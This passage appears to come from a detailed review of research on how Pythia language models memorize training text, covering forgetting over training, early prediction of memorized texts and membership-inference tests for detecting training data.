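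Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average for the trained texts rises from −5,000 to −4,980 and the average for the held-out texts rises from −5,100 to −5,088. The gains are 20 and 12, so the estimated memorization is 8. The held-out texts were harder from the start, but this does not affect the estimate because the formula uses only the changes. Comparing the two groups only at checkpoint c would have given a difference of 108, nearly all of it due to difficulty.

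The method depends on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on the texts from step g, the model would have improved on them as much, on average, as it did on the held-out texts.
- **No anticipation.** Training on a text has no effect on the model's predictions before it happens.

Random shuffling makes the first assumption plausible. It could still fail if the model improved at a different rate on the held-out texts than on the training texts, for instance because one set contained far more computer code. The second assumption is true almost by definition for a text that occurs once. If a text has earlier copies, however, the model may already have memorized it by step g − 1, and the formula would then give only a small effect for the later copy. Lesci and colleagues therefore used the models trained on the deduplicated Pile and focused on the first pass through it, up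 to step 95,000.

Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated all the text between two consecutive checkpoints as if it had arrived at once. From each such block they drew 10 batches at random and 10 sequences from each batch, for a total of 14,300 training sequences. They added 2,000 held-out sequences and measured all of them at 96 points, from step 0 to step 95,000. They use "instantaneous memorization" to mean the effect of a text at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. By then, the model has trained for another 500 steps on average, or about a billion tokens.

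Larger models memorized more text and retained it for longer. The 70M model showed no lasting memorization. The pattern over training was similar enough across sizes that the 410M model's results predicted the 12B model's well. The 70M and 160M models were less predictive, possibly because their training was unstable.

**Time since the text.** The effect of a text shrank as training went on, then levelled off after about 25,000 steps, or 52 billion tokens. By step 95,000, the estimates for many of the earlier blocks were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The most recent blocks had the largest effects. With only 100 sequences per block, the estimates could easily miss a small remaining effect, so they do not show that the model had completely forgotten the early texts.

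Instantaneous memorization was strongest early in training and declined along with the learning rate. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate changes the weights more at each step, so the model learns new text strongly but also overwrites more of what it learned before. Near the end of training the steps are smaller, so the model learns new text less strongly but retains it longer.

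This explanation fits the results, but the Pythia runs cannot confirm it. They all used the same shape of learning-rate schedule, so the decline in learning rate always coincided with more prior training. Testing the explanation would require runs with the same data order but a different schedule. Part of the recency effect would also occur without it, because the models had less time to forget the last blocks before the measurements ended.

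Lesci and colleagues recommend using early batches for text that a model should not memorize. Biderman and colleagues had given the same advice for a different reason.

### Why the two results differ

Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different measures and statistical methods. The main difference between the measures is that log-probability changes a little for every text, while extractability changes only when a text crosses a high threshold, which fewer than 2% of sequences do. In the example above, the ferry notice became 400 times as probable but might still not be extractable. The 2024 method also subtracts the improvement that would have happened anyway, and it tracks when each text arrived, which the pooled Poisson plot does not.

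Both results could therefore be true. The average recent text may be easier for the model to predict while the share of extractable text hardly changes over the training run. Lesci and colleagues note that the two measures agree if a model could never have produced the text without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for long and complex passages but not for short or simple ones.

Studies of word-for-word memorization differ on whether the rate is even across training. *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* (Leybzon and Kervadec, 2024) reports that the rate is highest early in training and at the very end, and lowest in the middle. Leybzon and Kervadec attribute this partly to models retaining most of what they memorize early on. If so, putting sensitive text first could be the wrong choice for the texts most at risk of extraction.

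Two of Pythia's creators, Stella Biderman and Mohammad Aflah Khan, have since accepted that order matters. In *Position* (2026), they and their colleagues write that the first experiments suggested order made no difference, but that later work with better methods confirmed the original hypothesis. They cite Lesci and colleagues, and a test by Kuditipudi and colleagues that uses training order to trace where a model came from. They present the episode as good scientific practice because researchers stated a prediction in advance and responded to a null result by improving their methods.

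The evidence supports the prediction that models remember recent text better, at least when researchers measure log-probability. It does not support the reason given for that prediction, that the model has had less time to work late text into its representations. Lesci and colleagues instead suggest forgetting and the learning rate as explanations, and they found that a text's immediate effect is weaker late in training.

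### How much models forget

Before Pythia, Tirumala and colleagues found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) that larger models memorize faster and forget less during training.

A controlled experiment provides the best evidence that models forget text that appears early in training. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a suite similar to Pythia but inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text. They randomly chose which texts to insert and how often, from once to 256 times, and removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus. Six models, each with 1 billion parameters, received the inserted texts at different phases of training. The models could forget text that did not appear again, and Wei and colleagues advise developers to place sensitive data early in training.

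The design of the Hubble timing runs also helps to explain why the 2023 Pythia study found little effect of timing. In the Hubble runs, all copies of an inserted text fall within one phase, and the model then has time to forget them. In Pythia, copies of a repeated text are spread over the whole run, so the model keeps training on it. Moving sensitive text to the start of training would therefore help only if the developer moved every copy.

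Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern when they tried to tell from a model's loss whether a text had been in its training data. At step 99,000, texts from recent training steps were slightly easier to identify than older ones. This advantage shrank and then levelled off, and it seemed to shrink faster in smaller models.

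Some memorized texts appear not to fade steadily as training continues. Duan, Khona and colleagues followed complex texts that the 1B model was trained on early, apparently only once. At checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 43,000, they gave the model 32 tokens of a text and counted the edits needed to make its output match the next 64. The model never memorized most of these texts. For the few it did, the edit counts rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend, and the model later recalled some texts it seemed to have forgotten, although it had not been trained on them again.

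They then made small random changes to the weights 200 times and, for each text, kept the version that came closest to it. This recovered texts that were hidden at step 10,000 but would resurface by step 20,000. It did not recover texts that the model never memorized or had not yet been trained on, so the matches were not just luck. Checking only what a model recites at its last checkpoint could therefore underestimate what it has memorized.

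These texts may have occurred more than once. *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that the search for repeats covered only the period of training under study and required a match of at least 30 tokens. The texts it prints include an automated message from an Ubuntu help channel and a website disclaimer. Both kinds of text recur with small changes, and the search could have missed such variants. Huang, Yang and Potts concluded that reported cases of memorization after a single exposure are probably illusory. If they are right, the lasting memories in the 1B model may come from repeated templates.

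In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), Prashanth and colleagues counted memorized sequences at successive checkpoints of the 12B model. The total grew more slowly than it would have if the model had memorized a constant share of the text it received and forgotten none of it. About 86% of the way through training, near step 123,000, the number of texts that the model could rebuild from a template or other regular pattern rose suddenly.

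### When a model absorbs text best

Biderman, Khan and colleagues also write that models are most "absorbent" around 10–20% of the way into training, although the models have more unused capacity before then. In Pythia, this 10–20% window would be between steps 14,300 and 28,600. The researchers credit the finding to "Duan et al., 2024". Two papers on memorization in Pythia fit that citation, but the researchers' reference list contains only the one on identifying training data.

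For that paper, Duan, Suri and colleagues took texts from the 100 steps before each checkpoint and tested how well they could distinguish these from a fixed set of texts that the model had not been trained on. Their results were little better than chance at the very start, improved rapidly within a few thousand steps and then gradually worsened. The peak was therefore early, but well before 14,300 steps. The test is also only an indirect measure of how much of the text the model has absorbed, because it measures how easily a particular method can detect recent text.

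They suggest that the model at first predicts everything badly, then overfits while it has been trained on little text for its size, and later generalizes better. Lesci and colleagues found a similar early peak and linked it to the learning rate. Because the learning rate falls as the amount of text grows, researchers cannot use Pythia's checkpoints to tell these explanations apart.

The study by Duan, Khona and colleagues does not support the 10–20% figure either. They deliberately skipped the first 10,000 steps, and they followed texts from early in training instead of comparing texts that arrived at different times. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite as related evidence that early checkpoints of RoBERTa, an older language model, were the best starting point for training a hate-speech detector, but this concerns learning a new task, not memorizing text. The evidence supports an early peak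 in Pythia, but not specifically at 10–20%.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite "Duan et al., 2024" for a second claim, that later checkpoints memorize more readily, even when the text is unlike the training data. The more likely source is the study by Huang, Yang and Potts, who inserted new text into the training of Pythia checkpoints. They used 100 passages from web pages published after the Pile was complete and 100 scrambled versions of those passages.

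The experiments differed in how often the text appeared in training, which may explain why one found an early peak and the other found that later checkpoints memorize more readily. Duan, Suri and colleagues tested text soon after the model had trained on it, usually for the first time because the corpus was deduplicated. Huang, Yang and Potts repeated their passages about once every 10,000 to 100,000 examples, or every 10 to 100 steps. A high learning rate may matter most for a single exposure, while a more capable model may benefit more from repetition. Nobody has yet tested this by varying learning rate and model capability separately.

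## Which texts are memorized, and how early it can be predicted

An engineer about to train a large model may know that the corpus contains texts the model should not memorize, such as private letters. Testing the finished model would show which ones it can recite, but only after the engineer has paid for the whole run. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Stella Biderman and six co-authors used Pythia to test two cheaper ways to find out: training a smaller model on the same text and examining an early checkpoint of the large model. They counted a text as memorized if it passed the 32-token test for extractability.

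### Small models and early checkpoints as predictors

The researchers judged each predictor by its precision and recall. Suppose the corpus contains a ferry company's letters, and the finished model will memorize 100 of them. A trial model memorizes 50 letters, which serve as its predictions, and 45 of these are among the 100. Precision is the share of the predictions that are correct, 45 ÷ 50, or 0.90. Recall is the share of the letters memorized by the finished model that were predicted, 45 ÷ 100, or 0.45.

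The engineer needs high recall above all. A false warning makes the engineer discard or change a cheap trial run needlessly, but if the prediction misses a letter, the engineer learns that the full model can leak private text only after training it.

The table below shows how well each predictor did for the standard 12B model, in order of the compute required. The compute figures use the study's approximation that compute equals 6 × parameters × training tokens.

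| Predictor | Share of the 12B run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M, finished | 1.4% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M, finished | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1B, finished | 9% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B after 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
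| 12B after 65 million | 44% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B after 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B after 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B after 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Precision was high throughout. If a small model memorized a text, the 12B model nearly always did too. Recall was low for every predictor that took much less compute than the full run. The 12B model memorized 1.62% of its training sequences. For a text that the 70M model did not memorize, the chance was still 1.3%, so the engineer would have learned almost nothing from the trial. If the 6.9B model did not memorize a text, the chance falls to about 0.34%, but training that model takes more than half as much compute as training the 12B model.

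Early checkpoints of the 12B model did no better than fully trained smaller models for the compute they used. The finished 1B model had slightly higher recall than the first 12B checkpoint and needed little more than half the compute. At 58% of the compute for the full 12B run, the finished 6.9B model reached a recall of 0.795 and the 12B checkpoint 0.711. The comparison is not quite even, because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences, which is all the earliest checkpoint had trained on.

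Biderman and her co-authors also compared checkpoints of different-sized models trained with the same amount of compute, at many budgets. With less than about 1% of the full run's compute, a larger model stopped early had better recall than a smaller one trained for longer. At around 1%, size made no difference, and above about 10%, the smallest model that could use the whole budget did best. They advise engineers with more than about 1% of the full run's compute to train the smallest model that can use it all without exceeding the final run's number of tokens, and to put the sensitive texts at the start of the smaller model's training data.

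The study's first draft was more optimistic. Because of an error in the analysis code, it reported a recall of 0.918 instead of 0.500 for the earliest 12B checkpoint, and concluded that checkpoints were better predictors than smaller models. Biderman and colleagues still credit the study with that finding in their 2026 position paper, but the corrected numbers support it only for precision, and only at some budgets. A later passage in the position paper is more consistent with the correction, describing both methods as insufficient and the problem as open.

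### Three kinds of memorized text

Small models miss some kinds of text far more often than others. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, USVSN Sai Prashanth and colleagues sorted the texts that the deduplicated Pythia models memorized into three kinds. In their terms, a model recites a text that occurs often in the corpus, reconstructs one that follows a simple pattern, and recollects any other memorized text.

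| Kind | Rule | Example | Copies of the example | Memorized by 70M | Memorized by 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | More than five copies | A New Testament passage on who will inherit the kingdom of God | 175 | 362,550 | 1,566,369 |
| Reconstruction | At most five copies, and the text repeats itself or counts upwards | The whole numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 | 30,430 | 55,114 |
| Recollection | At most five copies and no such pattern | An encyclopedia entry on the Israeli settlement of Revava | 2 | 18,468 | 249,733 |

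Even in the deduplicated corpus, the same passage can occur in many documents that otherwise differ. Many of the recited texts are Bible verses, software licences, legal boilerplate or standard code that web developers copy from page to page. The models memorized a larger share of code than of ordinary language in all three groups.

This also helps explain why deduplication reduced memorization only modestly. The deduplicated 12B model memorized about 1.28% of its training sequences, compared with 1.62% for the standard model. That is a drop of about a fifth, although the deduplicated corpus has 31% fewer tokens than the 300 billion used to train the standard models. Biderman and her co-authors suggest that the second pass over the smaller corpus may have offset some of the benefit.

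Between the 70M and 12B models, the number of recited texts grew about fourfold and the number of recollected texts more than thirteenfold. Even if the 12B model memorized everything that the 70M model did, the smaller model's memorization could predict at most 23% of the recited texts and 7% of the recollected ones. The lower limit applies to the texts that matter more for privacy, because a private letter is more likely to occur once or twice in the training data than hundreds of times.

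Prashanth and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each of the three kinds of text to predict whether a text was memorized. The inputs included the number of copies, the rarity of the tokens, how far the text could be compressed, and its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. In all three groups, texts with predictable continuations were more likely to be memorized. Among texts with few copies, those with rare tokens were less likely to be memorized. The three regressions predicted memorization better than a single one for all texts, though many of their positive predictions for recollected texts were wrong. Because the perplexity came from trained models, the regressions could not have forecast memorization before training.

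Additional copies made memorization more likely for texts with up to five copies but had hardly any effect beyond that. The weak effect above five copies may be partly due to the method. Copy counts run from one to many thousands, and a linear model fitted to that range can easily miss the difference between ten copies and a thousand.

**Growth during training.** The study concludes that memorized texts accumulated more slowly than training text and that reconstruction jumped late in the run, but its counts contradict both conclusions. After 16% of training, the 12B model had memorized about 163,000 sequences, or 9% of its final total. It then added more in each interval than in the one before until 86% of the way through training. The second pass through the corpus may account for some of the later growth, but it began only at 69% of the run. Reconstruction grew steadily, by roughly 8,000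 sequences per interval. The apparent jump comes from the study's percentages for the finished model, which do not match the counts beside them. The study lists reconstruction as 4.1% of the final total, but the counts give 2.9%.

### How much repetition a text needs

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts estimated how often memorized texts occur by searching about 10 million training sequences for 16-token pieces of them. The median text memorized by the 160M model occurred about once in 25,000 sequences. For the 6.9B model, it was once in about 110,000, or some 1,300 occurrences over a full training run. Larger models therefore need fewer copies, but the typical memorized text still appears many times during training.

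The same search shows that additional copies still raise the chance of memorization well beyond the fifth. For the 160M model, texts that occurred once in 50,000 sequences, or about 2,900 times in a run, had a less than even chance of being memorized. Texts that occurred once in 10,000 sequences, or about 14,600 times, were very likely to be memorized.

A few memorized texts seemed much rarer. Huang, Yang and Potts read through the 6% of the 6.9B model's memorized texts that fell below one occurrence in 5 million sequences, and found four patterns:

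- In 54% the text followed a template, and the prompt supplied the part that varies. An example is computer code that defines one function to read a value and another to set it.
- In 21% the corpus contained other versions with different spacing, punctuation or wording, as with a psalm in several printings.
- In 17% the text was a numbered list or repeated itself.
- In 8% it combined common phrases by a rule visible in the prompt, such as drug names followed by their abbreviations.

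In many of these cases, a checkpoint from before the text appeared in training could already produce it or something very close. The recollected texts in the Prashanth study probably include many of the same kind. Its printed examples are largely legal and religious passages, and its two rules for patterns would miss most templates. Prashanth and colleagues tested whether such texts are respelled versions of common ones. They found that texts with more near-matches in the corpus were no more likely to be memorized, and suggest instead that the model learns the small differences between versions. The two studies also count copies differently. Searching for exact 32-token passages finds fewer copies than searching for 16-token pieces, so a text can be rare in one study and common in the other.

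To test the effect of a single exposure, Huang, Yang and Potts took the 2.8B and 6.9B models at step 80,000 and trained them for 200 more steps, with one new text in the first batch. They did this for 16 texts and for scrambled versions of the same texts. At its best, with batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9B model reproduced about 12 tokens in a row from the original texts and 5 from the scrambled ones. Smaller batches produced longer matches, so the result depends on how much else the model learns in the same step. The experiment favoured memorization more than Pythia's own training did. Its learning rate was about twice Pythia's at that stage, and the new text made up a larger part of its batch than it would have in Pythia's batches of 1,024 much longer sequences. Pythia is therefore very unlikely to have memorized an arbitrary text word for word after one exposure.

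The longer experiments by Huang, Yang and Potts also address a question that the Pythia runs leave open: whether later checkpoints memorize more readily because their learning rate is lower or because they are better models. When all the checkpoints of a given size were trained at the same learning rate, the later ones still memorized longer stretches of repeated text. A higher rate increased memorization at every checkpoint. At least for repeated text, then, model quality affects memorization independently of the learning rate.

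One reason may be that a better model has less to store. The researchers compared each 160M model trained on the inserted texts with a twin that had not seen them. The twin still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorized passages, so the first model needed only its general knowledge of language to predict those tokens.

### How far the 32-token test can be trusted

The prediction results could have depended on the choice of a 32-token continuation, so Biderman and her co-authors repeated the analysis with 64 tokens. Recall fell from 0.197 to 0.140 for the 70M model and from 0.795 to 0.775 for the 6.9B model. The pattern across model sizes stayed the same, and it also appeared in the deduplicated models.

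A text's memorization score is the share of the 32 tokens that a model gets right. The scores of the 12B model had a large peak at 1. If a model had a fixed chance of getting each further token right, very few texts would reach a perfect score, and the model would soon make a mistake on most of those that did. The peak therefore means that models continue most memorized texts correctly well past the 32nd token, which is why a longer test changes little.

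The test is less reliable for individual texts. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, published by Florian Eichin and colleagues in September 2026, retested samples from the public list of texts that the Pythia models have memorized. Between 10% and 20% of the texts failed the test on the researchers' own hardware. Only a small share of the tokens differed, which the researchers attribute to slight numerical differences in hardware and software. Even rare token changes can affect many passages. If each token had a 0.5% chance of changing, about 15% of 32-token continuations would contain at least one change.

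A finished model run on different hardware might thus reach a recall of only 0.8 to 0.9 when predicting its own published list. Small differences between predictors near that level are therefore weak evidence that one is better. The list for the 160M model may also be faulty. Prashanth and colleagues left that size out because its results were so far out of line that they suspected a fault in the data.

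### Following memorized texts through training

Eichin and colleagues studied what happens during training to the texts that a model ends up memorizing. They used six sizes of the deduplicated models, from 160M to 6.9B, and concentrated on the 1B model. For each size they chose 32 recited texts, 32 recollected texts and two comparison groups of 32 texts that the finished model had not memorized. Texts in one comparison group had more than five copies each, and texts in the other had five or fewer. They left out code and repeating patterns.

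**Splitting up a change in loss.** The change in the weights at each training step is a sum of parts. Every text in the batch contributes one, and so does weight decay, a rule that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero. A further part, momentum, carries over from earlier batches. Eichin and colleagues calculate the effect of each part on the text they are following:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

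- **Sensitivity** is how strongly the text's loss reacts to movement of the weights. It is the length of the loss gradient, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones.
- **Update size** is how far this part of the update moves the weights.
- **Alignment** is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, from −1 to 1. At 1, the update moves the weights in the direction that reduces the text's loss fastest. At 0 it has no effect on the text, and below 0 it makes the loss worse.

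Suppose a text has a sensitivity of 5. Its own copy in the batch contributes an update of size 0.02 with an alignment of 0.3, which lowers the text's loss by 0.03. The other texts together contribute an update of size 0.1 with an alignment of −0.05, which raises the loss by 0.025. The loss falls by 0.005 overall, so the model has learned the text only slightly better.

In the 1B model, the average loss on the recited texts had separated from that on the comparison groups by step 256, and the loss on the recollected texts by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorized texts, nearly twice the share in the comparison groups. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much of memorization happens while the model is learning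 basic language skills, or even before.

At step 1,000, the recollected texts already had lower loss than the comparison texts. This gap is useful for prediction, but it is not evidence of early memorization. The model had seen only about 1% of the deduplicated corpus by then, so a text with five copies scattered at random had about a 5% chance of having appeared even once. Since the model could not yet have memorized most of these texts, they must have been easier to predict from the start, perhaps because the corpus contains similar passages, as Huang, Yang and Potts found for apparently rare texts.

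Memorized texts differed from the comparison groups more clearly in alignment than in sensitivity or update size, where they did not stand out consistently. When Eichin and colleagues added a recited text to a batch, the resulting update had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that text's own loss, compared with about 0.25 for recollected texts and 0.18 for the comparison groups. The same amount of training therefore helped the model more with the texts it would go on to memorize.

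From step 256 onwards, updates from the rest of the training data increasingly raised the loss on recited texts. Weight decay had a similar effect. For recollected texts, the alignment with other training data stayed close to zero. Eichin and colleagues infer that other text keeps overwriting what the model has learned of a recited text, so the model needs more copies to restore it, whereas recollected texts use directions in the weights that other text mostly doesn't change. The overwriting was concentrated in the lowest layers and weaker in larger models, which fits the earlier finding that larger models forget less.

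The measurements fit this account but cannot establish it on their own. If the loss on a text stays level while new copies keep pushing it down, other updates must be pushing it up by the same amount. So the negative alignment may be a result of frequent repetition as much as a reason the text needs it. Stronger evidence comes from the Hubble experiments, in which models forgot inserted texts once the copies stopped.

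**Early prediction.** Eichin and colleagues then tested whether a simple linear classifier could tell the 64 memorized texts from the 64 others at a given checkpoint. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At step 256, the classifier was 67% to 69% accurate for the 1B model. At step 10,000, its accuracy was 84.4% using the loss alone and 90.6% using both the loss and the new measures, a difference of eight texts out of 128. The combined classifier peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. For the 6.9B model at step 10,000, accuracy was 77.3% with the loss alone and 88.3% with the combination.

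The tasks differ, so this result isn't directly comparable with the recall of 0.500 from the 12B checkpoint at 16% of the run, although it looks much better and comes earlier, at step 10,000 (7%). Only about one sequence in a hundred in the full corpus ends up memorized. At that rate, if the classifier for the 1B model were wrong equally often on memorized and unmemorized sequences, roughly one in nine of its warnings would be right. An engineer could accept this for a small set of sensitive texts. A bigger obstacle is that the researchers fitted the classifier with labels from the finished model, which an engineer would not have during training.

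**Removing memorized texts.** The researchers also added up each parameter's contribution to learning the memorized texts and set the parameters with the largest totals to zero. They left the embeddings alone because zeroing those damaged the whole model. With totals from the first 2,000 steps, zeroing 0.02% of the 1B model's non-embedding parameters made almost all the memorized texts fail the 32-token test. With totals from later in training, zeroing a tenth as many (about 16,000) was enough, and the loss on the comparison texts rose by less than 0.1. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, removing a single attention head had a similar effect. In the 1B model, this left 6 of the 64 texts extractable but raised the loss on the comparison texts by about 0.25. The researchers found no such head in the larger models.

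This result is easy to overrate, because a single wrong token means the text no longer counts as recited. A model that still got each token right 95% of the time would complete only about a fifth of the 32-token passages. Huang, Yang and Potts found that a model can still recite texts after the use of methods meant to remove them. They applied three such methods to a small GPT-Neo model, then varied the prompts by moving the starting point or replacing a word with a similar one. With the varied prompts, the share of texts that the model could still recite in full rose from 22% to 56% for two of the methods. Eichin and colleagues did not report testing varied prompts in this way.

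Most of the removed parameters were in the attention layers, which may not be where the texts are stored. Huang, Yang and Potts found that a 160M model with frozen attention could still memorize frequently repeated texts, at about 80% of the usual length, by changing its other weights. Removing attention parameters might therefore stop a model from using the prompt to find a text that remains in its weights.

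**Limits of the study.** Eichin and colleagues used only 32 texts per group, so the averages could easily depend on which texts were selected, and some of the texts labelled as memorized had failed the memorization test on the researchers' own machines. They simulated the training updates by building one batch at each checkpoint from the end of the training data, inserting the texts of interest and calculating what a single step would do. They had no optimizer states, so they left out momentum and estimated the running average of squared gradients from 256 other sequences. EleutherAI lists optimizer states for a version of the 1B model, which would allow at least a partial check. The comparison texts also came from the end of the data, so for much of the run the model had not yet trained on the rarer ones, which may explain part of the later gap in loss.

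### Prediction before fine-tuning

Prediction works much better when a trained model already exists. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B and models from two other families on a million sequences from each of six sources, including emails, books, code and chatbot conversations. They counted a text as memorized if the model reproduced 50 tokens exactly after a 50-token prompt, and they excluded texts that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

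The researchers then used the original model to measure every text, including how well it compresses, how high its loss is, and how much the loss falls after one trial training step on that text alone. They trained a classifier on one fine-tuning run to predict memorization from these measurements, then applied it to new texts. They scored the classifier by how often it ranks a random memorized text above a random unmemorized one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Pythia, the score ranged from 0.900 for chatbot conversations to 0.999 for books.

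For practitioners, it is more useful to know how much text they would have to inspect. In tests with Pythia, the 1% of new web texts predicted to be riskiest included 94.6% of those the model went on to memorize. The figure was 32.8% for code and only 7.2% for chatbot conversations, partly because the model memorized more than 1% of the conversations. Removing the riskiest 10% of texts before fine-tuning a model from the Qwen family eliminated memorization of web text and cut the rate for code from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% of the code lowered the rate only to 3.65%.

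Borkar and colleagues also linked memorization to repetition. They compared memorized texts with unmemorized ones that were equally easy for the model to learn. In most cases, phrases from the memorized texts occurred far more often elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Pythia's original training text, the Pile, is public, so they could show that the texts Pythia learned fastest tended to share more phrases with it.

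The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had memorized between 93% and 95% of the texts memorized by the 0.5-billion-parameter model, along with many others. This matches the high precision and low recall in Pythia. A classifier that learned from the small Qwen model still ranked the large model's memorized texts well, with scores of 0.965 for web text and 0.909 for code, though only 0.734 for chatbot conversations. The properties that make a text easy to memorize seem to be similar across model sizes, even though larger models memorize many more texts.

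Memorization is harder to predict in pretraining because the model starts from random weights, and its loss before training is almost useless for predicting which texts will later be easy to learn. The model needs some training first, and the minimum amount is still unknown. None of these studies has trained a classifier on results from a small, finished Pythia model and then used it to rank texts with an early checkpoint of a larger one. Eichin and colleagues say their measures require too much computation to use on a whole corpus, but an engineer with a few thousand sensitive letters would need to compute them only for those letters.

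## Telling whether a text was in the training data

Anyone with the training corpus can search it for a text. But few developers publish their data, so people who suspect that a model was trained on their writing usually have to infer it from how the model responds to that writing. Researchers call this membership inference. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

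A model can have trained on a text without being able to repeat it. For example, training could make a ferry company's notice 400 times as probable without making it extractable. Someone testing for membership needs the whole text and learns only whether the developer trained on it, while someone extracting the text needs only its opening and learns the rest. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found no correlation between how easily they could identify a text as a member and how easily they could extract it.

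To measure how well a membership test works, researchers need texts that they already know were or were not in the training data. Pythia's training texts are public, and the Pile's creators held back a random sample of about 0.2% of the corpus for validation and testing. Researchers can therefore draw members and non-members from the same sources and years.

A test gives each text a score, and a higher score means that the text looks more like training data. Researchers usually judge the test by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which Borkar and colleagues also used for their classifier. The curve shows how many members (texts in the training data) the test catches, and how many non-members it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a text changes. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Suppose three members score 9, 6 and 4, and three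 non-members score 7, 5 and 3. The member scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. An accusation that a model was trained on a text should carry little risk of a false alarm, so researchers also report the share of members caught when the test flags only 1% of non-members.

### Tests on single texts

Duan, Suri and colleagues compared five methods on deduplicated Pythia models of six sizes, from 70M to 12B. They took samples of up to 200 words from seven of the Pile's sources and from the Pile as a whole.

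- **Loss** treats a low loss as evidence of membership.
- **Reference** subtracts the loss of a second model, to allow for texts that any model would find easy.
- **Zlib** divides the loss by the text's compressed size, for the same purpose.
- **Neighbourhood** compares the loss with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text.
- **Min-k%** looks only at the tokens the model found least likely.

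The table gives the AUC of each method for the 12B model.

| Source | Loss | Reference | Zlib | Neighbourhood | Min-k% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.517 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.683 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.512 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.530 |
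| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.495 |
| Hacker News | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.533 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.521 |

Only code gave scores above 0.6. The reference method did best overall, but its scores may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the reference model that worked best out of several. Larger models were a little easier to test. On the whole Pile, the reference method's score rose from 0.511 for the 70M model to 0.558 for the 12B model.

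Duan, Suri and colleagues offer three reasons for these low scores. One is that training on hundreds of billions of tokens makes a model generalize well, so it predicts unseen text almost as well as text it has trained on. Another is that large models make only about one pass through their data. In a separate set of models trained for different numbers of passes, the scores rose steadily with each pass. Hayes and colleagues found the same in a controlled comparison, where a model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through a dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it.

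The third reason is that the distinction between members and non-members is blurred. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in held-out arXiv papers also occur in the training data, as do 77% of those in held-out code. The definition of a member is also very strict. When the researchers replaced one random token in a training text, the tests almost always classified the result as a non-member, although someone worried about privacy would regard it as the same text.

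The methods could also have been too weak, so Hayes and colleagues tried the likelihood ratio attack, which takes much more compute. They trained many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that each text was in the training data of only some models. They then checked whether the target model's loss on a text was closer to the losses of the models trained on it or to those of the others. They trained over 4,000 models and used 128 for each attack. For target models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for one pass, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The attack clearly did better than guessing, but it often misclassified individual texts, even with resources that no ordinary auditor has. Pythia's 1B model was trained on roughly 15 times as much text per parameter as these models, which probably makes its training texts even harder to identify.

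### When the comparison texts differ

Some earlier studies had reported scores above 0.7 for large models, typically using texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members. Duan, Suri and colleagues recreated this design with Wikipedia, taking members from the Pile's copy, made before March 2020, and non-members from articles created from August 2023 onwards. For the 12B model, the AUC of the reference method rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

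The apparent improvement in detecting training data came from the difference in the articles' dates. The newer articles contained names and events that were absent from the training data, so the model predicted them less well than it would have predicted an unseen article from 2019. Their seven-word overlap with the training data averaged only 13.9%. A company that compared its old letters with its latest ones could likewise find apparent evidence of training in a model that was trained on none of them.

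Differences in topic or format can have the same effect, even within the Pile. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) includes a "blind" classifier that uses only the texts, not the model. In tests of Pythia 2.8B, this classifier had an AUC of 0.79 on code and 0.67 on mathematics, almost as high as the loss method's 0.81 and 0.68. On the four other sources it was at chance. The loss method's high score on code is therefore suspect, but differences in topic or format don't fully explain it. With false positives limited to 1% of non-members, the blind classifier identified no members among the code samples, while the loss method identified 37%.

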